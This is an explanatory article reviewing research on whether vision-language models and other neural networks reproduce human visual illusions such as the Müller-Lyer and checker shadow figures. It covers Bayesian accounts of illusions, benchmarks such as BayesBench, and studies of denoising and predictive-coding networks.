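# Do multimodal models inherit human perceptual illusions and systematic judgment errors?

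## Illusions, biases and three explanations for a human-like error

The Müller-Lyer illusion is a drawing of two parallel lines of equal length with short fins at their ends. On one line the fins spread outward, like the tail of an arrow. On the other they fold back over the line, like arrowheads. Most people see the line with the outward fins as longer, even after measuring both. In *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder*, Watanabe (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 5.5 which line looks longer in newly drawn versions of the figure. When the model chose a line, it almost always chose the one people would pick.

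Claude Sonnet 5.5 is a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text as input and answers in text. Developers train such models on pictures and text made by people, so it is not very surprising that some of the models' mistakes look human. The reason for the resemblance is much less clear. The model may interpret an illusion somewhat as a person does, it may repeat what people have written about a famous illusion, or it may perceive images so poorly that it matches human answers only by chance. The explanation matters to anyone who wants a model to check human work, because a model that makes the same mistakes as people will fail to catch them.

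### Illusions, biases and random error

A perceptual illusion is a stable mismatch between how a stimulus is and how it appears to an observer. This definition needs a standard for how a stimulus is. If the standard were physics, which describes a table as mostly empty space, every sight of a table would be an illusion. The psychologist Richard Gregory proposed counting only systematic discrepancies from simple measurements, such as those made with a ruler or a light meter. *The Nature of Illusions* (Tyler, 2022) builds on that proposal and adds that observers must be able to check the facts for themselves and that the appearance must stay distorted after they do.

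The Müller-Lyer figure meets both requirements. Its fins are the inducer, the part of an illusion figure that causes the effect, and without them the lines look equal. Psychologists can also measure the effect. In *Is there a neural common factor for visual illusions?*, participants adjusted one shaft until it looked as long as the other. The difference between the shafts' actual lengths after this adjustment is the size of the illusion for that person.

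People can misjudge shades of grey as well as lengths. In the checker shadow illusion, which the vision scientist Edward Adelson published in 1995, a cylinder casts a shadow over a checkerboard. A dark square outside the shadow and a light square inside it are the same grey on the screen, yet the one in the shadow looks much lighter. The neighbouring squares and the soft-edged shadow induce the illusion.

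An illusion differs from an ordinary slip because it pushes judgments in a particular direction. If a hundred people guess the length of a plain 10-centimetre line, some may say 9.5 and others 10.4, but the average will be near 10 because random errors cancel. Adding outward fins to the line shifts the guesses upward, and asking another hundred people will not bring the average back down. If x is the true length and x̂ is a guess, the systematic error is E[x̂] − x, the gap between the average guess and the truth, while the random error is the scatter of guesses around their average.

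A cognitive bias is a consistent departure from a stated norm of judgment. Anchoring is the standard example. In an experiment reported in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of their subjects. The subjects first said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was above or below the number on the wheel, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 among those who saw a 10 and 45 among those who saw a 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect. The norm here is that the two groups should have agreed, because the wheel carries no information about the United Nations. Few would dispute that norm, but experimenters choose the norms they use, and others are easier to dispute than a measurement with a ruler.

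Tversky and Kahneman introduced judgment with an example from vision. People judge distance partly by how sharply they see an object, a rule that mostly works but leads them to overestimate distances in poor visibility. In an earlier report version of the paper, Tversky and Kahneman (1973) noted that a sharply seen hilltop looks near even to someone who knows about the effect, though that person can learn to allow for it when deciding whether to climb. A question about an illusion can therefore be about either a person's impression or their considered answer.

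### What counts as a correct answer

The two lines in the Müller-Lyer illusion are equal in length, but one looks longer. The correct answer therefore depends on whether the question is about actual length or appearance, and researchers have asked about both. The benchmark in *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) uses the question "Are the two horizontal lines equal in length?", which is about actual length, so the correct answer for the original figure is yes. Watanabe asks "Which line looks longer?" in most conditions, where a person would name the line with outward fins, and "Which line is actually longer?" in one condition.

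Ullman (2024), in *The Illusion-Illusion*, asked an ambiguous question: "Which is longer, the blue line or the red line?" Ullman therefore scored replies to illusions on whether they were human-like rather than accurate. A reply counted as human-like if it reported the illusory appearance, or if it said that one line seems longer but is in fact the same length. This is sensible, but it gives the same mark to a model that is fooled and a model that explains the illusion. An accuracy score would also group different models together, because "They are equal" may come from a model that compared the lines carefully, one that recognized the figure, or one that says "equal" about any two lines.

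The checker shadow is a harder case because even the physical fact could be either the light that reaches the eye from each square or the paint on the depicted board, which is dark for one square and light for the other. The demonstration page *Adelson's Checker-shadow illusion* asks viewers which square is brighter, then points out that they were sensibly judging the material. The Perceptual Science Group @ MIT likewise explains that human vision in general serves to work out the shade of surfaces and is not very good at measuring light.

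Rogers (2022), in *When is an illusion not an illusion?*, concludes that the checker shadow is not an illusion, because anyone looking at a real board of that kind would be right to see a dark square and a light one. Tyler rejects this argument, holding that something is an illusion if observers can verify that what they see differs from what is there, even if science can explain why. Researchers can test models without settling this disagreement, but they need to specify in the question whether they are asking about the pixels, the paint or how the squares look. A model that calls the shadowed square lighter is wrong about the pixels but right about the board. The Müller-Lyer figure is the cleaner test because measuring its lines with a ruler gives the correct answer.

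"Looks" is also an odd word to apply to a machine. A model's reply that the top line looks longer does not establish that anything looks any way to the model. Ullman declines to argue about subjective experience, and the experiments on VLMs do not need to settle that question. They record which pictures and wordings produce which replies.

People who study animals have always had to work like this, and they have learned to distrust a first result. In *Truth is in the eye of the beholder*, dogs trained to choose lines by length at first seemed to perceive the Müller-Lyer illusion as humans do. The experimenters then paired a finned line with a plain line of the same length. The dogs chose the plain line 72% of the time when the fins pointed inward and 77% when they pointed outward. A length illusion should have pushed those two choices in opposite directions, so the dogs were apparently responding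 to some other feature of the drawings.

### How a picture reaches a language model

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each represented inside the model by a list of numbers. To add a picture, a typical VLM cuts the image into a grid of small square patches. An image encoder, a neural network trained on many pictures, turns each patch into a list of numbers that also reflects the patches around it. A second, small network converts these lists into the format of the language model's own tokens. The model then processes the patches together with the words of the question. *Illusions in Humans and AI* (Yang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes this arrangement as the latest step in a move from local appearance towards interpretation in context. A line can cross many patches, so no single token need contain its length. The model has to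 work out the length from where the line starts and stops, and a difference of a few pixels can easily get lost.

The training text matters just as much. It comes largely from web pages and books, where the Müller-Lyer figure has circulated since 1889, usually near a sentence explaining that the lines are equal and that one looks longer. Watanabe notes that the training data include the famous figures along with their explanations. A model can therefore have both correct answers available before it processes any part of an image.

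### Shared processing, recall and weak vision

The shared-processing explanation is that a model makes the same errors as people because it interprets the stimulus in a similar way, perhaps because it has learned similar expectations about the world from photographs. Ullman reasons that a learning system could arrive at many different methods for interpreting images, so if it is susceptible to the same illusions as people, its method may resemble theirs.

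The recall explanation is that a model recognises a known figure and repeats the answer people usually give for it. *HallusionBench* (2023) includes a reply in which GPT-4V, an early VLM from OpenAI, called two lines equal and mentioned an optical illusion, although one of the lines had been lengthened. Recall is hard to detect because the usual answer is often true of the unaltered figure. The error shows only when the figure is altered and the model still gives that answer.

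The weak-vision explanation is that a model errs because it cannot make out the property in question, so it guesses or falls back on a habit such as always answering "top". Ullman points out that a model that always answers "the blue line is longer" could look perfectly human on a set of Müller-Lyer images, while one that always answers "red" would get nothing right on the same set.

*Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar scheme, distinguishing memory override, visual-processing limits and competition between perception and memory. These correspond roughly to recall, weak vision and a mixture of the two. The paper starts from models that answer the classic figures correctly but fail to update their answers when the figures change. Its scheme therefore has no obvious place for a model that is fooled in the way people are, which would have to be explained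 by shared processing.

Four versions of the Müller-Lyer figure help distinguish between the explanations. The table uses the same question for each version: "Which line looks longer: top, bottom or same?" In the original, the top line has the outward fins.

| Version of the figure | Shared processing | Recall | Weak vision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original: equal lines, outward fins on top | Top | The stock answer, "top" or "same" | A guess or a habitual answer |
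| Inducers reversed: equal lines, outward fins on the bottom | Bottom | The stock answer again, unless the model has learned the rule about fins | No change that follows the fins |
| Inducers removed: equal plain lines | Same | "Same", or the illusion answer if plain lines still prompt recognition | A guess or a habitual answer |
| Truly unequal: fins as in the original, bottom line much longer | Bottom | "Same" or "top" | A guess or a habitual answer, unless the gap is coarse enough to register |

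The version without inducers is the control image. If the experimenter makes one of its plain lines longer, as Watanabe did by 10%, it also tests whether a model can detect a length difference of that size. If the model can, weak vision is a poor explanation for its errors on the version with fins.

The test in the last row of the table is fair only if the lines differ greatly in length, because people also misjudge lines of different lengths when the fins are in place. In *Specific visual expertise reduces susceptibility to visual illusions*, people without visual expertise judged Müller-Lyer lines correctly 87% of the time when the lengths differed by 28–36%, and experts 96%. Both groups did worse as the difference shrank. A model that misses a 5% difference when the fins mask it is therefore making an error that people make too, but it would be harder to explain as human-like if it called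 two lines equal when one was twice as long as the other.

Recall is the hardest of the three to rule out. Reversing the fins catches a model that has memorized "the top line" as its answer, but not one that has memorized the general rule, as textbooks usually put it, that lines with outward fins look longer. Such a model could identify the fins, apply the rule and give the human answer to every equal-line version in the table without any distortion in its estimate of length. Watanabe concedes that the models in the study may have learned how people describe these figures, and that the data cannot distinguish this from something more like perception.

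Testing a model on an unpublished picture does not fully rule out recall either. Scientific American's *What Does an AI Do When It Sees an Optical Illusion?* describes an informal test in which GPT-4V, like a human viewer, judged sashimi to be pink in a blue-filtered photograph that had never been online. The model could not have memorised an answer for that image, but it could have known that sashimi tends to be pink. Whether using that knowledge counts as recall or as a prior, meaning what a system expects before it looks at the evidence, is partly a matter of definition, and people's colour vision may rely on the same kind of knowledge.

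Finer measurements help more than new pictures do. *MindSet* (2024), a toolbox for running psychological experiments on neural networks, defines a human-like Müller-Lyer response as overestimating length with outward fins and underestimating it with inward fins, with larger errors at more acute fin angles. A model could get the direction of the error from a memorised sentence about arrows, but not the effect of the angle. *MindSet* and Rogers both report no known satisfactory explanation of the illusion in people, so researchers cannot check a model for a known human mechanism. They have to compare how people's and models' errors change as the figure changes.

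## Why a good visual system would have illusions

Psychologists have not agreed on a mechanism for the Müller-Lyer illusion, but they do have a general theory that illusions occur when the visual system makes sensible guesses about ambiguous images and some of those guesses are wrong. Geisler and Kersten (2002), in *Illusions, perception and Bayes*, give the example of a circle tilted away from the viewer, which can cast the same image on the retina as an upright ellipse. They trace the theory to the nineteenth-century scientist Hermann von Helmholtz, who proposed that people use implicit knowledge of the world to resolve such ambiguities automatically and without awareness. Someone who has mostly met circles will tend to see a circle, and will be wrong when the object is an ellipse.

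### A biased guess with a smaller error

Bayes' theorem turns this idea into arithmetic. The probability of a state of the world, given an image, is proportional to its prior probability multiplied by its likelihood, which is the probability of getting that image if the state is real. When the prior and the likelihood are both Gaussian (bell-shaped), the estimate with the lowest expected squared error is a weighted average:

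estimate = (τₘ × m + τₚ × μₚ) / (τₘ + τₚ)

Here m is the measurement, μₚ is the prior mean, and each τ is a precision, 1/σ², where σ is the standard deviation. A noisy measurement has low precision, so it gets little weight.

Suppose a glance at a stick gives a person a reading of 10 centimetres, with a standard deviation of 2. The person also knows that sticks of this kind average 8 centimetres, with a standard deviation of 1. The measurement's precision is 1/4 and the prior's is 1, so the measurement gets a weight of 0.25/1.25 = 0.2 and the prior gets 0.8. The estimate is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 8 = 8.4 centimetres.

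This estimate is biased. If the stick really is 10 centimetres long, readings from repeated glances will average 10, but the estimates will average 8.4. Using the estimate is still better than trusting the raw reading, which has an expected squared error of 2² = 4. For the weighted average, the random part of the error is 0.2² × 4 = 0.16, and the squared bias, averaged over all sticks of this kind, is 0.8² × 1 = 0.64. The total is 0.8, a fifth of the error from the raw reading.

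The weighted average is more accurate than the raw reading only on average, across the sticks the person expects to see. It does worse for any stick more than about 2.4 centimetres longer or shorter than 8 centimetres. Only about one stick in 70 is that unusual, but people who draw illusions look for such cases. A wrong prior does more harm. If the sticks actually averaged 12 centimetres, the expected squared error would rise from 0.8 to about 11, and the person would do better to ignore the prior.

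The formula also makes it harder to distinguish shared processing from weak vision. Doubling the noise in the glance, to a standard deviation of 4, moves the estimate from 8.4 to about 8.1, because a noisier measurement gives the prior more weight. A model with weaker vision than people but similar priors should therefore show larger illusions than they do. If a model fails on the control image, its errors on the full figure may still reflect a prior, but those errors alone aren't enough to tell.

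### Why faint patterns seem to move slowly

The best-known application of the theory is to motion. In *Motion illusions as optimal percepts*, Weiss, Simoncelli and Adelson (2002) set out to explain why people sometimes misperceive the direction of a rhombus that moves horizontally across a screen. People see it move diagonally if it is thin and low in contrast, but horizontally if it is fat or high in contrast.

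Someone who sees a moving edge through a small window can tell only how fast it moves at right angles to itself, because any sliding along the edge is invisible. Each edge is therefore consistent with a range of velocities. Earlier theorists had proposed rules for combining the edges, such as averaging their right-angle motions or finding the one velocity that fits them all, but no single rule matched what people see.

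Weiss and colleagues replaced these rules with the assumptions that local measurements are noisy and that slow motion is more common than fast motion. They represented the second assumption with a Gaussian prior centred on zero speed. The edges of a thin rhombus run in nearly the same direction, so many velocities fit them almost equally well, and the slower ones point diagonally. At low contrast, the measurements are too imprecise to rule out these slower velocities, so the prior favours them. The edges of a fat rhombus differ more in direction, so few velocities other than the true one fit them well.

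The model has one free parameter, the ratio of the measurement noise to the spread of the prior. Three people viewed faint rhombuses, from thin to fat, and used a cursor to show which way each seemed to move. With the parameter fitted, the model matched their answers closely, and making the parameter ten times larger or smaller did not change the pattern. Weiss and colleagues also applied the model to published data on moving stripes. Because the prior is centred on zero, the model lowers every speed estimate, especially when contrast is low. People also judge faint stripes to be slower than high-contrast ones moving at the same speed, which may be why drivers tend to speed up in fog.

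The prior is the weak point of this explanation. Weiss and colleagues admit that they had no direct evidence for its shape, and they adjusted the free parameter by hand for each experiment. Their basic model also failed to reproduce exactly how perceived speed depends on contrast, so they needed an extra stage to improve the fit. A theorist who can choose a prior after seeing the illusion can explain many illusions. Geisler and Kersten call the speed prior an educated guess and recommend estimating such priors from natural scenes.

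### Expectations measured from photographs

The light that reaches the eye from a grey surface is the illumination multiplied by the surface's reflectance, the share of light it reflects. As *What visual illusions tell us about underlying neural mechanisms and observer strategies* explains, countless combinations of the two give the same product. A surface that reflects 30% of a bright light gives the same light meter reading as one that reflects 60% of a light half as strong. A visual system can tell them apart only by making assumptions about typical scenes.

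Hirsch and Tal (2020), in *Color Visual Illusions*, measured what is typical in a large collection of scene photographs. They trained a neural network on patches of the photographs, 16 pixels square, until it could assign a likelihood to any patch. For each illusion, they then made 256 versions of a patch that differed only in the shade of the target area. One illusion was simultaneous contrast, in which a grey square looks lighter on a dark background than on a light one. In the photographs, the centre of a patch usually resembles its surroundings, so a mid-grey centre on a dark background is lighter than most centres on such backgrounds and has a high percentile rank. On a light background, the same grey has a low rank. Hirsch and Tal assume that the rank determines how light the grey looks, a rule they take from earlier research on human vision.

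The direction of an illusion depends on that rule as well as on scene statistics. The weighted average from the stick example would pull the grey towards what its surroundings suggest, making it look darker on the dark background, but people see it as lighter. An inference about lighting would give the right direction, since a dark background is some evidence of dim light, and a surface that looks mid-grey in dim light must be fairly pale.

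The percentile rule has one impressive success. Hirsch and Tal used it with a single network to predict the correct direction of both simultaneous contrast and White's illusion. In White's illusion, identical grey blocks replace parts of black and white stripes. The blocks on the black stripes look lighter even though they border more white than the other blocks do, which is the opposite of the usual contrast effect. Hirsch and Tal did not predict the strength of either effect, and they left illusions of length and size to future work.

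*Is visual perception WEIRD?* (Amir and Firestone, 2025) describes a 2005 study in which Howe and Purves used a laser scanner to record the distance of every point in photographs of grass, trees and gentle slopes. They searched the images for places that matched the lines and fins of the Müller-Lyer length illusion, and checked how long the physical source of each line was. Lines with outward fins tended to come from longer objects. An observer who had learned this regularity would have reason to judge such lines as longer.

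This argument also applies to observers that aren't human and have never been told what humans see. A VLM's image encoder learns from photographs of the same world, so it could acquire the same expectations and make the same errors without copying them from people. *What Are Lightness Illusions and Why Do We See Them?* (Corney and Lotto, 2007) reports human-like lightness errors in networks trained only to work out the reflectance of surfaces in artificial scenes. But a model trained on still photographs has no obvious way to learn that slow movement is common. And an encoder trained to match pictures with captions may never need to judge reflectance or length, in which case training would do little to teach it the relevant priors.

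The theory also suggests a way to test whether a model's error comes from a prior or from memorisation. An error from a prior should grow gradually as the picture gets fainter or noisier, while a memorised answer should stay much the same until the figure becomes unrecognisable.

### Wiring and culture as rival causes

Some vision scientists think that much simpler machinery produces many illusions. *A model of colour appearance based on efficient coding of natural images* (Troscianko and Osorio, 2023) describes a model built from fixed filters, each of which responds to contrast at a particular scale. A filter does not respond to contrasts below a threshold and saturates above a fixed multiple of it, so it can signal only a few distinct levels. The model does not represent surfaces, shadows or depth. Troscianko and Osorio estimated the number of levels from one experiment on how people judge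 greys, then tested the model on about 52 other effects of brightness and colour. It predicted the direction of almost all of them, including shadow illusions that other researchers attribute to inferences about lighting.

This theory is only partly a rival to the statistical one, because Troscianko and Osorio set the strength of each filter so that natural images use all the scales equally, which makes scene statistics a reason for the wiring. The two theories' predictions for machines differ, however. If the limits of the filters cause the illusions, a network with similar limits should show them, and a VLM that codes contrast in some other way might not, however many photographs it has processed. The same may hold for illusions of length. *Complex cells decrease errors for the Müller-Lyer illusion* reports a human-like bias, larger for more acute fins, in a network modelled on the brain's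 visual pathway. Noise and blur do not clearly separate the two theories, because one wiring account attributes the Müller-Lyer illusion to the loss of fine detail.

The strongest evidence that the illusion is not learned from experience comes from children who were born blind. Amir and Firestone describe nine children in India, aged 8 to 16, who had surgery for dense cataracts. Within hours of first seeing clearly, all nine judged the line with outward fins to be longer, in every version of the figure. Blindfolded adults who trace a raised version of the figure with a finger also experience the illusion, and in one experiment the effect was about as large by touch (30%) as by sight (28%). The touch result is hard to explain by how scenes project onto the retina. Evolution could have built the statistics of natural scenes into the human visual system, which would explain the children's results.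 A VLM did not evolve, so it would have to get the same expectations from its training data.

A third group of researchers attributes some illusions to culture. In the 1960s Segall and colleagues reported that students in Evanston, Illinois, showed a large Müller-Lyer effect, while San foragers in southern Africa showed almost none. They proposed that people who grow up among rectangular buildings learn to read the fins as the corners of walls. Amir and Firestone argue that this explanation is almost certainly false. They point out that guppies raised in a tank with gravel and plants also choose the line with outward fins, and that Howe and Purves found the regularity just as strong in natural scenes as in scenes with buildings.

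The wider question is still open. In *Beyond Muller-Lyer*, Kroupin, Davis and colleagues (2025) reply to Amir and Firestone with data from a much larger set of illusions, and report profound differences between people in rural Namibia and people in Britain and the United States. The most striking difference is in the Coffer illusion, which people can see as rectangles or circles. In *Major urban-rural differences in perception of a visual illusion*, 97% of British and American participants saw only rectangles or saw them first, while 96% of Himba participants from traditional villages saw only circles or saw them first. Both shapes are in the picture, so this is a difference in what people notice, not an error like misjudging a length. But Kroupin and colleagues also report differences in the café wall illusion, where straight lines look tilted.

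If culture matters, a model trained mostly on pictures of cities should make city dwellers' errors, and training the same model on rural scenes should change them. If Howe and Purves are right about the Müller-Lyer figure, switching to rural scenes should not change the model's errors on that figure. Developers could run this experiment on a model much more easily than psychologists could on children.

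### A direct test in language models

Ma, Wang and Fountas (2025), in *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs*, tested whether models weigh evidence and expectation as the formula requires. In the four tasks of their benchmark, BayesBench, a model estimates the position of a marker on a line, the ratio of two line lengths, the straight-line distance between the ends of a winding path, or the duration of a conversation from its transcript. The first three tasks come as text, an image or both. None of the tasks uses a famous illusion figure, so a model cannot recall the usual answer. They tested nine models, all released by 2025, and turned off step-by-step reasoning where they could.

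Each task has three sessions with short, medium and long ranges of values that partly overlap. The model receives its earlier trials and answers along with each new item, so it can form an expectation about the range. If it uses that expectation, it should overestimate small values and underestimate large ones, as people do. Meta's Llama-4 Maverick showed this pull toward the mean in one of the line-ratio experiments. The pull appears as a slope below 1 when answers are plotted against true values.

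A slope below 1 is weak evidence by itself. A model that hedges by answering near the middle will also produce one, and a nearly perfect model will show no pull at all. Ma and colleagues therefore tested five variations that should each increase the weight on the prior: telling the model that the data were noisy and that it should act as a Bayesian observer, giving it the range of recent values, blurring the images by a constant amount, blurring them by a growing amount, and supplying a longer history. A model scored 0 on a variation if it had almost stopped using the stimulus. Otherwise, it scored +1 if the weight rose or stayed the same and −1 if it fell, for a maximum of 5 per task.

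| Model | Line ratio | Marker location | Path distance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini | 5.0 | 5.0 | 1.9 | 11.9 |
| Llama-4 Maverick | 3.2 | 4.4 | 3.3 | 10.9 |
| GPT-4o | 0.8 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 6.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.5 | 5.0 | 0.0 | 6.5 |
| Phi 4 Multimodal | 2.4 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 5.5 |
| Qwen2.5 VL 32B | −2.0 | 5.0 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 1.1 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| Mistral 24B | 1.5 | 1.0 | −0.9 | 1.6 |
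| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 1.7 | −1.3 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

More accurate models generally scored higher, and the best were about as accurate as the human participants or better. But the scoring is generous, because it counts a lack of change as a success and lets a model earn a point by following an instruction to behave like a Bayesian. The test also concerns expectations that a model picks up within a session. A model could handle those well without having learned anything from photographs about fins or shadows, so a high score makes a Bayesian origin for any illusions it has more plausible but doesn't show that it has illusions.

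BayesBench also measures how models combine text with images. The best linear combination weights each source by its precision, just as the formula weights a measurement and a prior. Ma and colleagues estimated these precisions from each model's text-only and image-only answers, then compared the error of the best linear combination with the model's actual error when given both sources. In the line-ratio task, many models correctly gave the image less weight when it was blurred. Llama-4 Maverick had a lower error than the best linear combination, which suggests that it combined the sources more flexibly.

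OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini was among the most accurate models but combined text and images poorly. On the path task, its error from text alone was 1% of the error from always giving the middle value, and its error from images alone was 20%. Because the image's errors were 20 times as large, it should get roughly 1/400 of the text's weight. But the image noticeably influenced the model's combined answers and made them less accurate than they could have been. Ma and colleagues conclude that a model can score well on accuracy while handling uncertainty poorly. GPT-5 Mini relied too much on the image, whereas a model that recalls the stock answer to an altered illusion relies on it too little.

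## Illusions in networks that have never read about them

BayesBench limited recall by leaving out famous figures. Researchers can rule out recall more firmly by testing networks that have never processed a written description of an illusion. If a network trained only to remove noise from photographs responds to an illusion as people do, the cause must be its training images, its task or its architecture.

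Such a network, however, cannot say how a figure looks to it. Researchers have to measure something else, such as the shade of a square in the picture the network produces or the activity of units inside it, and then argue that this corresponds to what a person reports. The results depend heavily on which measure they choose.

### Brightness and colour

In *Convolutional Neural Networks Deceived by Visual Illusions*, Gomez-Villa, Martín and colleagues (2018) trained three very small networks on photographs, one to remove noise, one to remove blur, and one to correct for the colour of the lighting (colour constancy). Each network outputs an image, so the researchers could feed it an illusion and measure the target areas in the output. They used five classic figures, including White's illusion.

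In greyscale, the denoising and deblurring networks each reproduced four of the five human effects, though not the same four. The colour constancy network reproduced three. In the Dungeon illusion, people see grey squares as closer in shade to the pattern around them, but the deblurring and colour constancy networks shifted the squares the other way.

Small changes in a network's design also changed its illusions. Adding layers that merge neighbouring units reversed the greyscale Dungeon effect in a denoising network, and adding connections that skip layers mostly removed it. The original network's effects were weaker in finer patterns, whereas people see stronger effects in them.

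*Visual Illusions Also Deceive Convolutional Neural Networks* (Gomez-Villa, Martín and colleagues, 2019), a follow-up from the same group, tested six small networks and a published 17-layer denoiser. In about 80% of cases, the small networks shifted the targets in the same direction as human perception does. The researchers then simulated a standard experiment on human colour vision, in which a person sees a patch on a coloured background and adjusts a second patch, on a neutral background, until the two match. In the simulation, the researchers searched for the colour that produced the same network response on the neutral background as the original patch did on the coloured one.

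The small networks' matches moved towards the colour of the background, whereas people's matches move away from it. This second test is better because it doesn't assume that a network's output picture is what the network "sees", and its results are in the same units as human ones.

A simple mechanism may explain part of the mismatch. Gomez-Villa and colleagues found that one of the small networks worked largely like a blur within each colour channel. A blur mixes a background's colour into the patch on top of it. This would agree with human judgments in figures such as the Dungeon illusion, where people's judgments also shift towards the surroundings, but not in the matching test. Blurring would not explain why the small networks also reproduced the illusion in a greyscale figure where people's judgments shift away from the surroundings.

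The 17-layer denoiser had the smallest illusions, and most of its greyscale shifts did not match human ones. It reconstructed pictures almost perfectly, so its errors could only be small. Gomez-Villa and colleagues suggest that such illusions appear in any system that has to perform basic visual tasks in natural surroundings. The 17-layer network's results fit poorly with that view, but they fit the Bayesian account, in which the prior has little influence when measurements are precise.

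Image classifiers do not output pictures, so researchers have to test them for illusions less directly. In *ImageNet-trained deep neural network exhibits illusion-like response to the Scintillating Grid*, Sun and Dekel (2019) tested VGG-19, a 19-layer classifier trained on about 1.3 million labelled photographs. The scintillating grid has white dots where grey lines cross on a black background, and people see dark spots flashing inside the dots. Sun and Dekel made the dots lighter in 21 steps, from black to white, and measured how much the final layer's response differed from its response to black dots.

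The distance should keep growing as the dots get lighter, and it did when Sun and Dekel removed the grid lines, which also removes the illusion for people. With the lines in place, the distance peaked at a whiteness of 0.55, on a scale from 0 to 1, and then fell, as if white dots resembled black ones more than grey dots did. In an earlier experiment with eight people, the illusion began at about 0.60. But the effect was much weaker in ResNet-152, a deeper classifier, and Sun and Dekel call their evidence preliminary. Their only explanation for why a falling distance should correspond to seeing dark spots is the intuition that the illusion makes white dots more like black ones.

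### Motion and missing edges

The rotating snakes illusion is a still picture of coloured rings that seem to turn. In 2018 Eiji Watanabe, Akiyoshi Kitaoka and colleagues reported the effect in PredNet, a network that learns by predicting the next frame of a video. They trained it on footage from cameras people wore on their caps during a day at Disney World, then gave it the snakes picture as a series of identical frames. In the frames it predicted, the rings rotated in the direction people see. A similar picture that looks still to people produced no rotation.

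This result was attractive because some neuroscientists think the brain also works by predicting its input. Kirubeswaran and Storrs (2023), in *Inconsistent illusory motion in predictive coding deep neural networks*, reproduced it with the original group's trained network. They then trained ten new copies on twice as many frames from the same footage, starting each copy from different random weights. Four copies predicted rotation in the direction humans see, one predicted rotation in the opposite direction, and five predicted weak motion or no rotation. On a related illusion, four copies predicted clockwise rotation and four predicted anticlockwise rotation.

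None of the networks predicted rotation for a greyscale version of the snakes, which people still see rotating. Ten more copies trained on greyscale video didn't predict it either, so unfamiliarity with grey images doesn't explain the failure. People also vary in what they see. In a 1979 study of an earlier illusion of this type, 41% of participants saw no motion, saw it in the less common direction or saw it alternate. But the same training produced opposite illusions in different copies, so the original finding is better evidence about one network than about learning by prediction.

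Results have been more consistent for illusory contours, which are edges that people see where none exist. A Kanizsa square is made of four discs, each with a quarter cut out. The cut-outs face inwards, and people see a square covering the discs. In *Predictive coding feedback results in perceived illusory contours*, Pang, O'May and colleagues (2021) built a network in which each layer uses feedback connections to repeatedly predict the activity of the layer below. They first trained it to reconstruct small photographs, then to distinguish real squares from sets of randomly turned discs. They introduced the inward-facing arrangement only in the test.

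| Network | Real square | Discs facing inwards (illusion) | Discs facing outwards (control) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without feedback | 0.999 | 0.002–0.003 | 0.002 |
| With feedback, after 100 steps | 1.000 | 0.478 | 0.201 |

Each value is the average probability a network assigned to "square". The feedback network might have reached 0.478 by responding to the inward-facing corners, so Pang and colleagues also examined the pictures it reconstructed. With dark discs, the area inside the illusory square came out slightly lighter than the area outside, as it looks to people. The difference was about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.3 to 0.6 for a real square, but it was five to ten times larger than in the control figures.

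Removing the feedback made the illusion disappear. A network trained on shapes instead of photographs treated the inward-facing and outward-facing discs alike. These two controls make the study stronger than most in this area because they show that the effect depends on both feedback and training on natural images. The image encoder in a typical VLM has no feedback of this kind, so on this evidence it should not fill in the square, although a later part of the model might.

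### A search inside image generators

Image generators such as Stable Diffusion also learn by denoising, in which developers add noise to pictures and train a network to remove it. In *Denoising Models Develop Human-Like Perceptual Illusion Representations Across Architectures*, Ranka and Chopra (2026) looked for illusions inside six denoising models. Their main model, trained on photographs of churches, reduces a picture through successive layers to a compact representation, the bottleneck, and then expands it again.

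They used 35 colour illusions, each with two regions of the same colour that look different to people because their surroundings differ. They added noise to each picture, passed it through the model once, and compared the activity the two regions produced at each of 41 layers. Their measure, Cohen's d, is the average difference between the regions divided by how much that difference varies from picture to picture. By convention, 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 a large one.

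In the church model, d reached 0.66 at the bottleneck, a layer the researchers had chosen in advance. For comparison, they ran the same test on image classifiers. They say they tested three but list results for four.

| Model | Learned by | Peak d |
|---|---|---|
| Church model | Denoising | 0.66 |
| Bedroom model | Denoising | 0.57 |
| Face model | Denoising | 0.72 |
| Face model working on compressed images | Denoising | 0.98 |
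| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Denoising | 0.66 |
| DiT-XL/2 | Denoising | 0.71 |
| ResNet-50 | Classifying | 0.49 |
| ViT-B/16 | Classifying | 0.29 |
| VGG-19 | Classifying | 0.27 |
| ViT-L/16 | Classifying | 0.21 |

Ranka and Chopra conclude that learning to denoise matters more than architecture. Their best evidence is the gap between DiT and the two ViT models, which process image patches similarly but learned different tasks. Other results weaken this conclusion. In the bedroom model and both face models, d peaked in the layers that expand the picture again, not at the bottleneck. When they shuffled the labels of the two regions in the church model, the largest d anywhere in the network still exceeded 0.69 in one shuffle out of 20, so a peak of 0.57 found by searching another model is weak evidence. On pictures without added noise, the church model's peak was 0.47 and ResNet-50's was 0.44.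 One untrained copy of DiT scored 0.74, higher than the trained one.

A large d is not enough to make an illusion human-like, because units deep in a network respond to wide areas of a picture and so will usually respond differently to identical patches with different surroundings. The difference also has to match what people see. Ranka and Chopra tested this with FLODOG, an existing model of how people perceive brightness. Its predictions correlated well with activity in the best layers for two kinds of greyscale figure, with rank correlations of 0.78 for simultaneous contrast and 0.70 for the Hermann grid, where people see grey smudges at the crossings. Both correlations came from layers outside the bottleneck. On the 35 colour illusions, the average correlation was about zero. FLODOG does not cover colour, so this isn't evidence against the network, but it leaves the main result without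 a human benchmark.

Ranka and Chopra then varied the strength of two size illusions. In the Ebbinghaus illusion, a circle looks smaller among large circles than among small ones. In the Ponzo illusion, the upper of two equal bars looks longer because the lines beside them converge. The difference in the church model's activity changed steadily with the illusion's strength, with rank correlations of 0.98 and 1.00 at the best layers.

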